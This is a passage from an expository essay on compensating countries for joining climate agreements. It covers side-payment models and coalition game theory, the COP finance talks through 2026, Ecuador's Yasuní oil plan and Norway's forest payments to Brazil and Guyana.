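The most detailed recent estimate of such a bill comes from *Should We Stop the COPs?* (Bourlès, Laurent-Lucchetti and Rochet, 2026), whose title refers to the yearly UN climate conferences. The paper examines how far the world could cut its emissions if every country had to agree and the others compensated any country that would lose.

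In their model, each country produces goods, and each unit of output causes a fixed amount of emissions, which is high in some countries and low in others. Governments weigh up the interests of consumers and firm owners, tax revenue, and voters' concern about the climate. Left to itself, each government sets the carbon tax that suits it, and the result is the baseline. An imaginary organiser then gives each country a level of output and a payment *m*, which is negative if the country pays. The organiser tries to make global emissions as low as possible under two conditions, where *W* is a country's welfare as its government sees it:

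*W*(agreement) + *m* ≥ *W*(baseline) for every country

sum of all *m* = 0

The first condition is the participation constraint, and the second requires the members to fund the payments themselves. Because the payments cancel out, the organiser can keep tightening the agreement until its total costs equal its total benefits. In the three-state example, it would demand deeper cuts until the surplus of 45 was gone. The whole surplus goes into cutting emissions, and every country ends up exactly as well off as it was at the start. The organiser can reach this result by charging the same carbon price everywhere, though a lower price would make the world better off by the governments' own standards.

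Bourlès and colleagues fitted the model to 2018 data from 69 countries, which produce about 80% of the world's emissions. The highest carbon price that all of them would accept is $252 a tonne. In 2018, the average price in these countries was about $31, with the United States at $5 and China at $2. At $252, emissions would fall by 35%, more than the 28% that Bourlès and colleagues consider necessary to limit warming to 2°C.

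The transfers would come to about $2.4 trillion a year (rounded up to $2.5 trillion in the paper's introduction), or 3% of world GDP. The United States would pay $335 billion, five times its foreign aid budget for 2023. France and Italy would each pay between 5% and 8% of GDP. China and India would lose the most from the carbon price, so they would need the most compensation. Some small countries would get large sums for their size, such as Rwanda, which would receive more than 15% of its GDP.

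Governments could make the same payments by allocating emission permits and letting countries trade them. China would then get almost half of all the permits, and China, India and the United States together would get about 82%. Several European countries would start with a negative allocation, so they would have to buy more permits than they needed to cover their own emissions. These extra purchases would be their contribution.

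A less ambitious agreement would be cheaper. The cut of 28% would require transfers of $1.8 trillion, so the last seven percentage points cost another $600 billion a year. A carbon price of $70 and transfers of $271 billion would be enough to match the 10% cut that countries' Paris Agreement pledges would achieve.

### What the estimate depends on

| Assumption | Highest acceptable carbon price ($ per tonne) | Cut in emissions |
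|---|---|---|
| Main case | 252 | 35% |
| Governments count only damage in the next five years | 53 | 7.5% |
| Governments count all long-run damage | 563 | 59% |
| Carbon-intensive countries become 10% cleaner | 324 | 45% |
| They become 20% cleaner | 384 | 51% |
| They become 50% cleaner | 844 | 64% |
| China and the United States both stay out | 133 | 3.5% |

The results depend most on how much governments care about future damage, which nobody can observe directly. The best possible agreement achieves almost nothing if governments are short-sighted, but cuts emissions by more than half if they are far-sighted. The 35% figure assumes governments somewhere between the two, so it is better to treat it as an illustration than as a forecast.

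The model also assumes that each country's emissions per unit of output are fixed, so a firm facing a price of $252 a tonne can't cut emissions in the usual way, such as by replacing a coal boiler. It can only produce less. In the main case, world production therefore falls by 20%, and much of the remaining production moves to cleaner countries. If firms could switch fuels, the same cut in emissions would reduce output by less, and the countries that burn the most coal would need less compensation. The estimate of $2.4 trillion is therefore probably too high.

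The cleaner-technology rows assume that countries with above-median carbon intensity produce the same goods with fewer emissions. Complying then costs them less, and the organiser can ask for deeper cuts. The transfers shrink only if the organiser stops at the original 35% cut instead of demanding as much as it can. Some clean countries would lose their advantage over dirtier competitors, so Bourlès and colleagues include compensation for them as well. The calculation excludes the cost of developing or sharing the better technology.

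Wiegand (2021), in *Global Climate Change Mitigation, Fossil-Fuel Driven Development*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. He thinks rich countries would do better to develop clean technology and pass it on to poorer countries than to keep paying them to give up fossil fuels. The rich countries would first have to cut their own emissions heavily, even if the poorer ones did not join in at once.

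In other ways the estimate is too optimistic. It assumes that voters in the paying countries don't mind sending money abroad, even to a rival such as China. The economists describe their result as the most that voluntary agreement could achieve, and say that any reluctance to send money abroad would reduce it. The estimate also assumes that governments will sign even if they gain nothing. Real governments would want some gain, and providing it would mean smaller emissions cuts.

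### Do the poor have to pay the rich?

In this model, the money mostly goes from richer countries to poorer ones, the opposite of Posner and Weisbach's example of Bangladesh paying the United States. This is largely because poorer countries tend to emit more carbon for each dollar of output, so a uniform carbon price hurts them more. The United States would also produce less, but it would get higher prices for what it sold because production elsewhere would fall.

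Wiegand's model gives a more general reason. Rich countries industrialised first and have already had most of the benefit they can get from burning fossil fuels, so further emissions only harm them. Poorer countries still gain by emitting more, but each extra tonne brings them less than the one before, and the last brings them almost nothing while still harming rich countries. There is therefore always some amount that rich countries would pay, and poorer ones would accept, to prevent that last tonne.

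However, the direction of payment also depends on how Bourlès and colleagues measure what a government wants. They infer its concern about the climate from the carbon price it already charges or the estimated damage that a tonne of emissions does to the country, whichever is lower. In 18 of the 69 countries, including India, Bangladesh and the United States, the price is lower. They therefore treat a low carbon price in Bangladesh as a sign that the country would gain little from a cooler world, however many of its people live on flood plains. If they had used the estimated damage instead, Bangladesh and the United States would have needed less compensation and might even have had something to contribute.

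Posner and Weisbach have little reason to object to this method, because they also define a state's interest as whatever its government believes it to be. But a low carbon price is an unreliable guide to what a government believes its interest to be. A government may care about floods and still keep fuel cheap because it fears riots or has trouble collecting taxes.

Which countries lose also depends on the baseline. When the economists compare their agreement with a world in which every country keeps its Paris pledge, the United States becomes one of the losers. They count it as having pledged nothing, so in that world it benefits from other countries' cuts without having to make its own, and it would want compensation for giving that up. The model weakens the case for expecting payments from poor countries to rich ones, but it does not rule them out.

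### What governments have promised

The UN climate convention of 1992 has a rule much like the ozone fund's. Under Article 4.3, developed countries must provide "new and additional" money to cover the "agreed full incremental costs" of the measures that developing countries take under the convention. The article also mentions "appropriate burden sharing" among the payers but does not define it.

Governments negotiated round numbers rather than using this rule to calculate a bill. In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, and in 2024 they promised $300 billion a year by 2035. The 2035 goal is an eighth of the transfers in the main case above. It would be close to the $271 billion that would match the Paris pledges only if all of it were grants for cutting emissions, but loans, including private ones, also count towards the goal. Fabre reports that only $26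 billion of the $100 billion consists of grants. India had asked for at least $600 billion a year in grants or their equivalent.

Countries have also long disagreed about who should contribute. The convention's list of countries that have to pay dates from 1992 and does not include Singapore or Qatar, though both are now rich. Fabre describes a deadlock in which the newly rich countries refuse to be reclassified and the old payers won't give much more unless all rich countries do. The 2024 goal leaves this unresolved. Developed countries are to take the lead, and others may contribute if they wish.

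The United States, the largest potential payer, left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It sent no official delegation to the COP30 conference in Brazil, according to the Sunday Times' *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (2025). In the model of Bourlès and colleagues, the American contribution is about 14% of the total. Losing it would be serious, but the agreement might survive, because the remaining countries still achieve a cut of 27% when a group that includes the United States, Canada, Australia and Brazil stays out. The cut almost disappears if both China and the United States stay out. But China would join for the money, so the agreement can't easily do without the payers either.

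The next conference, COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall agreement. The immediate dispute was about fossil fuels. The European Union and others rejected a text that did not mention them, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Governments had made little progress on money either. Mint's *COP31's failure*, an opinion column, reports that India and other developing countries wanted to clarify how developed countries should meet their duty to pay under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement. Several developed countries preferred to include private investment and development banks. The EU's climate commissioner had said before the conference that talks about new money were "dead in the water".

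According to Libnanews' *COP31*, the conference adopted a two-year programme of talks on climate finance, including developed countries' role in providing it, with reviews in November 2027 and November 2028. The programme sets no new amount.

The conference also failed to set a baseline for increasing adaptation finance. At COP30, governments had called on rich countries to at least triple theirs by 2035, without agreeing on the starting amount. The target would be at least $75 billion from a baseline of $25 billion, or $120 billion from a baseline of $40 billion. The Mail & Guardian reports that the African negotiators criticised the failed text for leaving the baseline open.

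### Which of this money is compensation

Only a small part of climate finance compensates countries for complying with an agreement. Wiegand distinguishes money for cutting emissions from money for adapting to climate change, and loans that help a government through a cash shortage from payments that leave it richer.

If the country choosing between a $100 million coal power station and a $130 million wind farm borrowed the full $130 million at the market rate, choosing wind would still leave it $30 million worse off, because it would have to repay the loan with interest. If the loan were cheap enough that the repayments were worth only $110 million in today's money, it would be equivalent to a $20 million grant, leaving the country $10 million short. A donor could still report the full $130 million as climate finance.

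Adaptation finance serves another purpose. A country at risk of flooding wants a sea wall whether or not it has cut its emissions, and the money helps it cope with harm that other countries have mostly caused. The Loss and Damage Fund does the same for harm that can no longer be prevented. By COP31, 119 developing countries had requested about $2.8 billion from that fund, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. At the conference, donors pledged about $50 million to the separate Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

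In practice the categories overlap. A government may accept an emissions treaty because it comes with money for sea walls, in which case the adaptation finance works as a side payment. Many developing countries also make part of their pledges conditional on finance. This is probably the closest the Paris system comes to compensating countries for compliance, though no formula links the finance they receive to the cost of the cuts.

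Governments could also combine the two openly in a grand bargain. OECD countries would estimate how many deaths their current emissions will cause in poorer countries and pay for that damage, on condition that the recipients adopt a carbon price. Most of the money would go straight to citizens and communities as cash, and new taxes on the richest people and companies could help to raise it. This has a better moral basis than paying polluters to stop, because recipients would get what the payers arguably owe them anyway. But the payment would depend on the harm a country suffers rather than the cost of its carbon price, so a hot country with few emissions could receive much more than it needed to join, while a cold one that burns a lot of coal might be offered too little.

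### Sending the bill to later generations

All these schemes assume that somebody alive today has to pay. John Broome's "efficiency without sacrifice" is meant to avoid this, and *No Justice in Climate Policy?* (Bernstein 2016) explains how it would do so.

Stopping emissions produces a net gain that could in principle leave everybody better off, including the people who have to stop. Governments would begin with a carbon price, which would raise energy bills and reduce the value of oil and coal reserves. Broome thinks the revenue from the carbon price would not be enough to compensate everyone affected, so governments would have to borrow the rest.

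Broome and the economist Duncan Foley propose a World Climate Bank to organise the borrowing. The bank would sell bonds and use the money to fund clean investment and compensate consumers and producers. Bond buyers would put less into ordinary investments such as shopping centres and conventional factories, so people today could consume as much as before. Their descendants would inherit fewer factories but a better climate.

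Suppose cutting emissions costs people today $100 billion, and the bank borrows this sum to compensate them. If the money had gone into ordinary investments instead, their grandchildren would have inherited $200 billion. The grandchildren lose that $200 billion, but the cuts spare them $300 billion of climate damage, so they are still $100 billion better off. The debt need not burden them as a group, because some of them will owe the money to others who inherit the bonds.

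The arrangement works only if the grandchildren gain more from the cuts than they pay. If the cuts prevented just $150 billion of damage, the grandchildren would lose $50 billion without having had a say in it.

Broome calls these payments unjust because he thinks people have a duty of justice to stop emitting and no right to compensation for doing so. He proposes making the payments anyway because twenty-five years of negotiations have shown that governments will not ask their citizens for large sacrifices. He concedes that future people would do better if the present generation bore the cost, as economists such as Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus have recommended. But he thinks insisting on this makes a treaty less likely, and that without a treaty future people get nothing.

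Broome calls the payment a bribe from future people. Stephen Gardiner objects that people who don't yet exist cannot offer a bribe. The present generation takes the money in their name. If they would reject the deal, Gardiner calls it theft. If they would accept it only because of the danger we have put them in, he calls it extortion. Bernstein replies that both charges depend on how much one generation ought to save for the next, which Gardiner does not settle. She is more sympathetic to Broome than to Posner and Weisbach, partly because he wants most of the gain to go to the poor and to those who have emitted little. Broome and Foley would also pay owners of fossil fuels only the "true value" of their reserves. They think the market price is too high and that nobody deserves compensation for a bad investment.

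But states would still have to divide the bill, because the bank would need a regular income to pay interest on its bonds. If it borrowed East's $30 billion every year for ten years, it would owe $300 billion, and interest at 3% would be $9 billion a year. North and South would again have to choose whether to divide that according to gain or income. Broome and Foley suggest that the bank could take a share of carbon taxes or of government revenue. Bernstein would prefer a steeply progressive tax on national budgets, and warns that powerful states might try to dominate the bank. Borrowing makes the yearly bill much smaller, which may be enough to get a treaty through a parliament, but later parliaments would have to keep paying.

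### What voters in paying countries think

Kingston cites a 2020 American poll by the Program for Public Consultation, which asked people to judge arguments for and against financing the UN's development goals. One argument against was that it would be irresponsible to spend tens of billions on other countries while the United States had severe problems of its own, and that "each country should focus on solving their own problems". Among all respondents, 41% found this very convincing, while 25% found the argument in favour very convincing. Among Republicans, the figures were 64% and 7%.

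The poll measured how people reacted to arguments about aid, not whether they would vote for a climate treaty that included payments. Attitudes to aid are also an imperfect measure of attitudes to compensation. A taxpayer who dislikes foreign aid might still pay another country to close its coal plants if the alternative were more damage at home. In surveys that Pelc reports, many Americans accept buyouts.

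European support for development aid seems to depend partly on conditions at home. Kingston describes an analysis by Alain Noël and Jean-Philippe Thérien of the EU's Eurobarometer surveys. The more people saw serious inequality in their own country, the less they supported aid. Kingston takes this to mean that many voters want to deal with problems at home first. He also warns that support for aid is hard to measure, because people often know little about how much their country gives and like to appear generous to interviewers.

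None of these surveys included a question about sums like those in the 2026 model. In a country roughly the size of France, with 68 million people and a GDP of $3 trillion, a contribution of 5% of GDP would cost about $2,200 per person every year. Voters who say rich countries should help might answer differently if the question included that figure.

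## Keeping paid parties in the agreement

A payment of 30 covers East's loss, but East could do better by free-riding. If North and South go ahead without East, it avoids its compliance cost of 40 and still benefits from their cuts. Covering a state's loss may therefore not be enough to get it to join or stay.

### What a state gets by leaving

A state is more tempted to leave when the other states produce more of the benefit. Suppose North's compliance produces 20% of every state's benefit, East's 60% and South's 20%. If East stays out and the other two still comply, East gets 40% of its benefit of 10, which is 4, at no cost, so its price for joining rises from 30 to 34. The same reasoning applies to the states that gain from the agreement.

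| | Net result inside, before payments | Result outside if the other two carry on | Payment needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | +55 | +60 | 5 |
| East | −30 | +4 | 34 |
| South | +20 | +24 | 4 |
| Total | +45 | +88 | 43 |

All three states now want a payment, which leaves no state to make one. Together they would need 88, but the surplus is only 45, so no set of payments satisfies them all.

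Now suppose the agreement ends as soon as any state leaves. Each state would then get 0 by leaving, because no state would cut its pollution alone. North can pay East 30 as before, and no state gains by leaving. Whether payments work therefore depends on what the remaining states do after one leaves.

### Small coalitions

Economists have long disagreed about how many states a stable agreement can include. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts pessimists, who expect only "small stable coalitions", with optimists, who think a "grand stable coalition" of all states is possible.

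The pessimists assume that if a member leaves, the others carry on. They call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the example, North and South could form such a coalition. Their cuts would bring North 30 at a cost of 20 and South 12 at a cost of 10, so North would gain 10 and South 2. If either left, the other would stop too. East would stay outside and gain 4. The three states would gain 16 in total instead of 45, because East, the state that matters most, would not take part.

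*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the premise that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so staying in has to be in each member's interest. It concludes that these treaties can achieve little when many countries are involved. *Side-payments* (Sælen) reports that stable coalitions in this literature tend to have either few members and deep commitments or many members and shallow ones. In Barrett's work, stable coalitions also get smaller as the potential gains from cooperation grow, because a member has less to fear from leaving when the others gain more by carrying on without it.

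Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, also find that stable coalitions tend to include only some of the negotiating countries. They show that members can enlarge a coalition by paying others to join, in some cases until it includes everyone, but only with some form of commitment. In the example, East's entry would be worth 63 to North and South, who would pay East 34 to join. But once East is in, North can hope for 60 by leaving and South for 24. If both can bind themselves to stay, they keep 41 between them after paying East, compared with 12 if they go ahead without East.

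### The Chander–Tulkens transfers

Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, take the optimistic side. They look for agreements that no state or group of states could improve on by going its own way, a set game theorists call the core. They assume that if a group leaves, the remaining states stop cooperating and each does what suits it best. Under that assumption, they construct an agreement that is always in the core, which proves that the core is never empty.

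In that agreement, states make the cuts that are best for all of them together, and transfers divide the cost. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, give the formula. If *c* is a state's compliance cost, *C* is the total cost for all states and *s* is the state's share of the damage that a little more pollution would do to everyone, the state receives

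*T* = *c* − *s* × *C*.

A negative *T* means that the state pays. Each state gets its whole cost back, then contributes to the total cost according to how much the pollution hurts it. In the example, the total cost is 70, and a state's share of the total benefit of 115 can represent its share of the damage. The figures below are rounded.

| | Cost repaid | Contribution to the 70 | Transfer | Final position |
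|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 45.7 | −25.7 | +29.3 |
| East | 40 | 6.1 | +33.9 | +3.9 |
| South | 10 | 18.3 | −8.3 | +11.7 |

No pair of states could do better alone. The most successful pair, North and South, would make 12 without East, but here they end with 41.

These transfers favour the victims of pollution. If East suffered no damage, it would only get its 40 back, as it would under the restoration rule. Chander and Tulkens point out that other agreements in the core are more favourable to polluters. Sælen objects that rules like this one can make vulnerable poor countries bear much of the cost and sometimes even compensate rich ones. South, the poorest of the three, pays 8.3 here. It could reduce that to 0.5 by claiming that its benefit was only 15, and Chander and Tulkens accept that their formula is open to such misreporting.

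### Would the others really stop?

The 69-country climate model relies on the same threat, since a country that refuses its terms gets only the baseline. Sælen notes that several economists, including Barrett, doubt that the threat is credible. If East leaves, North and South are supposed to stop their own cuts, even though continuing the cuts would bring them 12 a year.

Chander and Tulkens reply that the others can tolerate a departure only if the state that leaves is unimportant. If it has a lot of pollution to cut, or pays a large part of the bill, losing it would hurt the others so much that they do better by threatening to break up, which should persuade it to stay. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, adds that farsighted states care about the final outcome rather than the immediate one.

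The example supports this reply for North but not for East. If North left, East and South would stop without needing to threaten anything, because continuing would cost them 50 a year for benefits of 32. North therefore cannot expect to get 60. If East left, however, North and South would have to sacrifice their own gains to punish it, and success would only reduce the payment from 34 to 30. They could keep 41 a year by paying the 34. A one-year standoff would cost them that 41, which they would need more than ten years to recover at 4 a year. East could reasonably bet that they would give in. South could make a similar bet, since North and East would still gain 8 by carrying on without it.

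Realistically, North gets 0 by leaving, East 4 and South 24. The total, 28, is less than the surplus, so payments can still keep everyone in the agreement. North could pay East 34 and South 4 and keep 17 for itself. The threat only has to be believable to the members with the most to gain by leaving. Such a threat is harder to arrange among a hundred states, because the others could carry on after almost any single departure.

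### Paying on results and holding the money

A state can also sign, take the money and not comply. Suppose East receives 45 at the start of each year, enough to give it an equal share of the surplus. It ends the year with 15 if it complies, but with 49 if it keeps the money and goes on polluting (the 45 plus the 4 it gains from the others' cuts). Paying East only after inspectors verify its cuts removes this temptation, because a year of cheating then brings it only 4. The ozone fund paid India this way.

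But East now has to trust the payers, because it spends 40 during the year and North may refuse to pay at the end. Sælen draws on work by the economist Michael Finus, who argues that side payments make it easier to discipline recipients but harder to discipline donors. A recipient that breaks its promise loses future payments, while a donor that does so saves both the cost of its own cuts and the money it would have paid.

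Escrow deals with this. North and South give the money to a third party before the year begins, and the third party pays East if it has complied or returns the money if it hasn't. Sælen suggests that multilateral funds could work the same way, holding donors' money until recipients deliver, though he leaves open whether the Green Climate Fund, the main UN climate fund, is likely to do so. Both sides would have to trust whoever judges the results. Escrow protects East only for the years that the payers have already funded. That may be too little if East can't easily reverse its compliance, for example because it has demolished its power stations, or if it has given up the leverage that made the others keep their promises.

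After that, North's interest in future gains gives it some reason to stay. If North alone pays East's 30, it gains 25 a year from the agreement. By quitting, it could get 60 in the first year, before the others react, and nothing afterwards. Quitting is worthwhile only if North values a dollar next year at less than about 58 cents today. Most finance ministries are more patient than that, but a government that expects to lose the next election may not be. Kerr, Lippert and Lou (2019), in *Financial Transfers*, study payments to countries that gain little from cooperation, in a model where the same countries interact repeatedly. They also find that cooperation lasts only if countries are patient enough.

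### Making each promise depend on the others

States may also hold back because they fear being the only ones to act. A treaty can guard against this with a minimum participation clause, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. The clause in the 1897 ban on sealing at sea protected the three states that had signed, but it also let Britain block the ban by not joining.

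A clause that required North, East and South to join before the treaty took effect would make the threat to stop legally binding. Each state would know that it would get 0 if it stayed out. But the clause binds the others only as long as they want it to. If East refused, North and South could sign a new treaty without East and gain their 12. A clause that covers only entry into force also would not deter a state from joining and leaving later. To do that, the treaty would have to end if membership fell below the minimum.

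*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes using laws passed by each country's parliament instead of a treaty. Each law would commit the country to certain emissions cuts if other countries make theirs. The idea comes from a compact under which American states promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined.

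In their example, country A offers by law to cut one tonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Countries B, C and D then each pass a law offering to cut 8 billion if the world cuts at least 30 billion. The offers total 34 billion, which meets every condition, so all four laws take effect at once. If D repealed its law, the remaining offers would total only 26 billion. B's and C's conditions would fail, and A would then have nothing to match. The laws already passed would end the cuts, so the states would not have to decide whether to carry out a threat.

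Such laws can also cover payments. North's law could commit it to paying East 34 a year if East makes its cuts. The laws are also flexible, since a country in a recession could lower its offer and the others' obligations would adjust automatically. But its parliament could also withdraw the offer altogether, and a country that has already cut its emissions unconditionally has less left to offer.

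The evidence for the scheme is still thin. Heitzig and colleagues tested it on computer agents that learned by trial and error. In a simple game, the agents did significantly better with conditional commitments than without negotiations, but they did not reach the outcome the theory predicts. Results in a larger climate model were mixed. All the simulations assumed that countries obey their own laws.

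The principle behind it has better evidence. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *Symposium on International Climate Negotiations*, report that agreements of the form "I will if you will" are the main source of lasting cooperation in laboratory experiments and natural settings. They think a large group can make such an agreement only if everyone commits to the same thing, such as a single carbon price. A common commitment is simpler to negotiate than a separate condition for each country, but the countries that lose by it would still want compensation.

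### Penalties for staying out

A penalty for staying out reduces the payment needed to get a state to join. East ends at −30 plus any payment if it joins, and at 4 minus any penalty if it stays out, so the payment and the penalty together have to reach 34. A tariff that cost East 34 a year could bring it in without any payment.

In the "climate club" that William Nordhaus proposed in 2015, members charge a carbon price at home and put tariffs on imports from countries outside the club. Sælen reports that Nordhaus's simulations produced high participation and large emissions cuts. If the threat of a tariff persuades everyone to join, nobody has to pay it and it costs the members nothing. If East stays out anyway, the tariff raises prices for the members' own consumers and East may retaliate, so, as before, carrying out the threat hurts the members too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties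 and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may be neither credible nor legitimate. He prefers separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

The prospect of payment can also encourage states to wait. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, who contributed to the symposium, argue that countries free-ride partly because they hope to receive compensation in later negotiations. They favour financial and trade penalties to make all countries join and comply.

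### How far payments alone could go

Sælen's simulation is a useful test of payments without penalties. It uses real data on the emissions, income and climate vulnerability of 140 countries and the European Union. One or more founders start a club whose members each spend 1% of GDP on cutting emissions. Members then pay other countries to join, one at a time. Each newcomer gets just enough to be no worse off than if it had stayed out.

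The table shows the results when a worldwide club would prevent $3 of damage for every dollar it spends on cutting emissions. Each cell gives the share of world emissions the club ends up covering, followed by the net payments per year.

| Founders | Only founders pay | All members pay | All members pay, but never a richer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 48%, $40 billion | 99.7%, $278 billion | 47%, $36 billion |
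| United States | 67%, $65 billion | 99.7%, $242 billion | 74%, $91 billion |
| United States and EU | 87%, $128 billion | 99.7%, $192 billion | 92%, $156 billion |
| China, United States and EU | 95%, $201 billion | 99.7%, $192 billion | 92%, $156 billion |

A fairness rule that bars members from paying anyone richer than themselves reduces what the club covers only a little if rich countries start it, but a great deal if China does. In the club that China founds and all members help to finance, the largest payment, $134 billion, goes to the EU. Under the fairness rule, that club covers only half as much.

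The results also depend on the benefits of cutting emissions. If each dollar prevents only $2 of damage and only founders pay, the United States and the EU cannot sustain a club, even together. With China, they can still cover 85% of emissions for $115 billion a year. Payments work this well because countries differ so much. If all countries were identical, each dollar would have to prevent $34 of damage for any of these clubs to survive.

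These figures probably overstate how well payments work, because the simulation assumes the commitment that Carraro and Siniscalco found necessary. A founder leaves only if the club makes it worse off than having no club, never just to free-ride, and all members keep their promises. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, a laboratory experiment on deliberate intervention in the climate, Ghidoni, Bosetti and colleagues (2021) found that side payments worked in theory but had only a modest effect on what people did, especially when several parties were involved. A treaty framework, which gave the players simpler choices, did moderately better.

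Payments face political obstacles too. Sælen cites the political scientist David Victor, who expects Western governments to be wary of paying to clean up the energy systems of competitors such as China and Brazil. Recipients in the simulation include Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Sælen notes that the $100 billion a year that developed countries have already promised could buy a good deal of cooperation if they made it conditional on emissions cuts. Penalties need no such budget, but they would leave East at −30, worse off than before anyone proposed the agreement, which is harder to justify when the polluter is poor.

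Combining payments with a penalty for leaving can avoid some of these problems. Suppose any state that leaves faces a penalty of 20 a year and the others carry on with the agreement. North would then get 40 outside the agreement instead of 60, and South 4 instead of 24. If North and South each paid 15 towards East's compensation of 30, North would be left with 40, South with 5 and East with 0. No state would gain by leaving, and none would be worse off than without the agreement. The penalty matters most for North and South, which gain from the agreement and have to keep paying East.

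## What climate deals promised, paid and achieved

Governments have delivered promised money less reliably in real climate deals than they usually do in models of side payments. Even when a government receives the money, it may not pass it on to the people who bear the loss.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered not to drill for about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. The oil lies in three fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini, known together as ITT. Ecuador put the revenue it would give up at $7.2 billion and asked the rest of the world for half, $3.6 billion over 13 years, while bearing the other half itself. Under the restoration rule, $3.6 billion would be the right amount only if Ecuador's own benefit from the intact forest were also worth $3.6 billion, which nobody had tried to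 establish.

Donors worried that Ecuador would take the money and drill later. So Correa's government agreed to let the UN Development Programme hold the contributions in a trust fund, and offered large donors certificates that entitled them to a refund if drilling began. But Ecuador would have to pay that refund itself after breaking its promise, and it had defaulted on some of its foreign bonds in 2008. Germany, an early supporter, backed away in 2010. Its development minister did not want to pay a country for not drilling, in case others asked for the same.

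By August 2013 the fund had received $13.3 million, less than 0.4% of the target. Correa gave up the plan and said the world had failed Ecuador. Oil production began in 2016.

In a referendum in August 2023, ten years after Correa gave up, 58.91% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the block without any payment, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal electoral de Ecuador rechaza demanda contra Yasunidos por referéndum petrolero* (2026). The block was then producing about 55,000 barrels a day, 11% of the country's oil, and bringing the state $1.2 billion a year. That is about $60 a barrel, close to the full price of crude, so the figure probably doesn't subtract production costs. Most voters in Orellana, the oil province where the block lies, wanted to keep it open. They had more to lose than voters in Quito, and the referendum offered them no compensation.

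The block is still open. Ecuador's Constitutional Court had given the government one year to dismantle it, but the government considered that unsafe and planned to take five. It closed the first of 247 wells in August 2024 (Morales, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*, 2024). In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to stop production there immediately to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two Indigenous peoples who live nearby and avoid outside contact. Human Rights Watch found that production had continued (*Ecuador*, 2026). In August 2026 the Waorani, whose ancestral land includes the park, were still demanding that the government speed up the closure (La República, *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero*, 2026). A month later the campaign group Amazon Watch protested that nothing had changed (*Three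 Years After Ecuador's Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows*, 2026).

If output had held steady, three years of delay would have brought in $3.6 billion before costs, the amount Correa once asked for. Output has probably fallen as wells closed, but the sum helps explain why a government short of money would be slow to close the rest. A payment to the treasury might have weakened that motive. It would have done less for oil workers in Orellana, since Correa planned to spend the fund mainly on renewable energy, conservation and social projects across the country.

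### Norway's price for standing forests

Norway's payments were more successful, partly because they depended on results. In 2008 it promised Brazil's new Amazon Fund up to $1 billion, at $5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that Brazil avoided emitting by clearing less forest than its ten-year average.

The calculation assumed that a hectare of forest held 100 tonnes of carbon, which becomes 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide when the trees burn or rot. At $5 a tonne, a hectare saved was worth about $1,800. In 2006 Brazil cleared roughly 14,300 square kilometres of the Amazon, 5,200 less than the average of 19,500 over the previous decade. That reduction comes to about 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or $950 million, so one year like 2006 could have used up almost the whole pledge. In practice the formula set a ceiling on what the fund could raise, and Norway decided how much to give.

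The $5 figure was chosen for convenience, not calculated from what farmers would lose, and it was far below the price of carbon in Europe at the time. Although Pelc describes the fund as a buyout, it did not pay farmers for each hectare they left uncleared, and a rancher who wanted more pasture was more likely to be inspected than paid. The fund mostly financed projects run by public agencies, researchers and charities, such as satellite monitoring, fire brigades, land registers and support for Indigenous communities.

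Forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from nearly 28,000 square kilometres in 2004 to under 4,600 in 2012. Norway was responsible for little of the fall, which began before it promised any money. Brazil had stepped up policing, restricted loans to farms that broke the law, and benefited from an agreement among traders not to buy soy from newly cleared land. Norway's payments rewarded a policy that Brazil had already chosen and probably made it easier to continue.

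Jair Bolsonaro, who became Brazil's president in 2019 with strong support from farmers, dissolved the committees that ran the Amazon Fund. Norway, which had by then paid about $1.2 billion, stopped paying, and so did Germany. Forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon reached about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned as president in 2023 and revived the fund, clearing fell again, to under 6,000 square kilometres in 2025. Because the donors paid for results, they avoided financing Bolsonaro's policy, but the threat of losing the money did not make him change it.

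Guyana had cleared hardly any forest, so it had little deforestation to reduce. Its government relied on an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that the country could earn about $580 million a year by cutting down its forests and using the land. In 2009 Norway promised up to $250 million over roughly five years, or $50 million a year, less than a tenth of the claimed loss. The price per tonne was again $5. The two governments set the baseline halfway between Guyana's own low rate of clearing and the average for developing countries, so Guyana could be paid for forest it might never have cleared. In return, Guyana accepted a limit on clearing well below that baseline, with payments shrinking if clearing rose above 0.056% of the forest a year and ending at 0.1%.

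Norway had paid about $190 million by 2015, but Guyana was slow to spend it. The largest item, $80 million, was meant for a hydroelectric dam at Amaila Falls. The American developer pulled out in 2013 because the opposition, which held a one-seat majority in parliament, would not support the project, and the money stayed in a bank account. Gold miners, who did most of the forest clearing, received no comparable payment for clearing less. When gold prices were high, clearing rose past the first limit and Norway reduced its payment, a loss that fell on the treasury rather than the miners.

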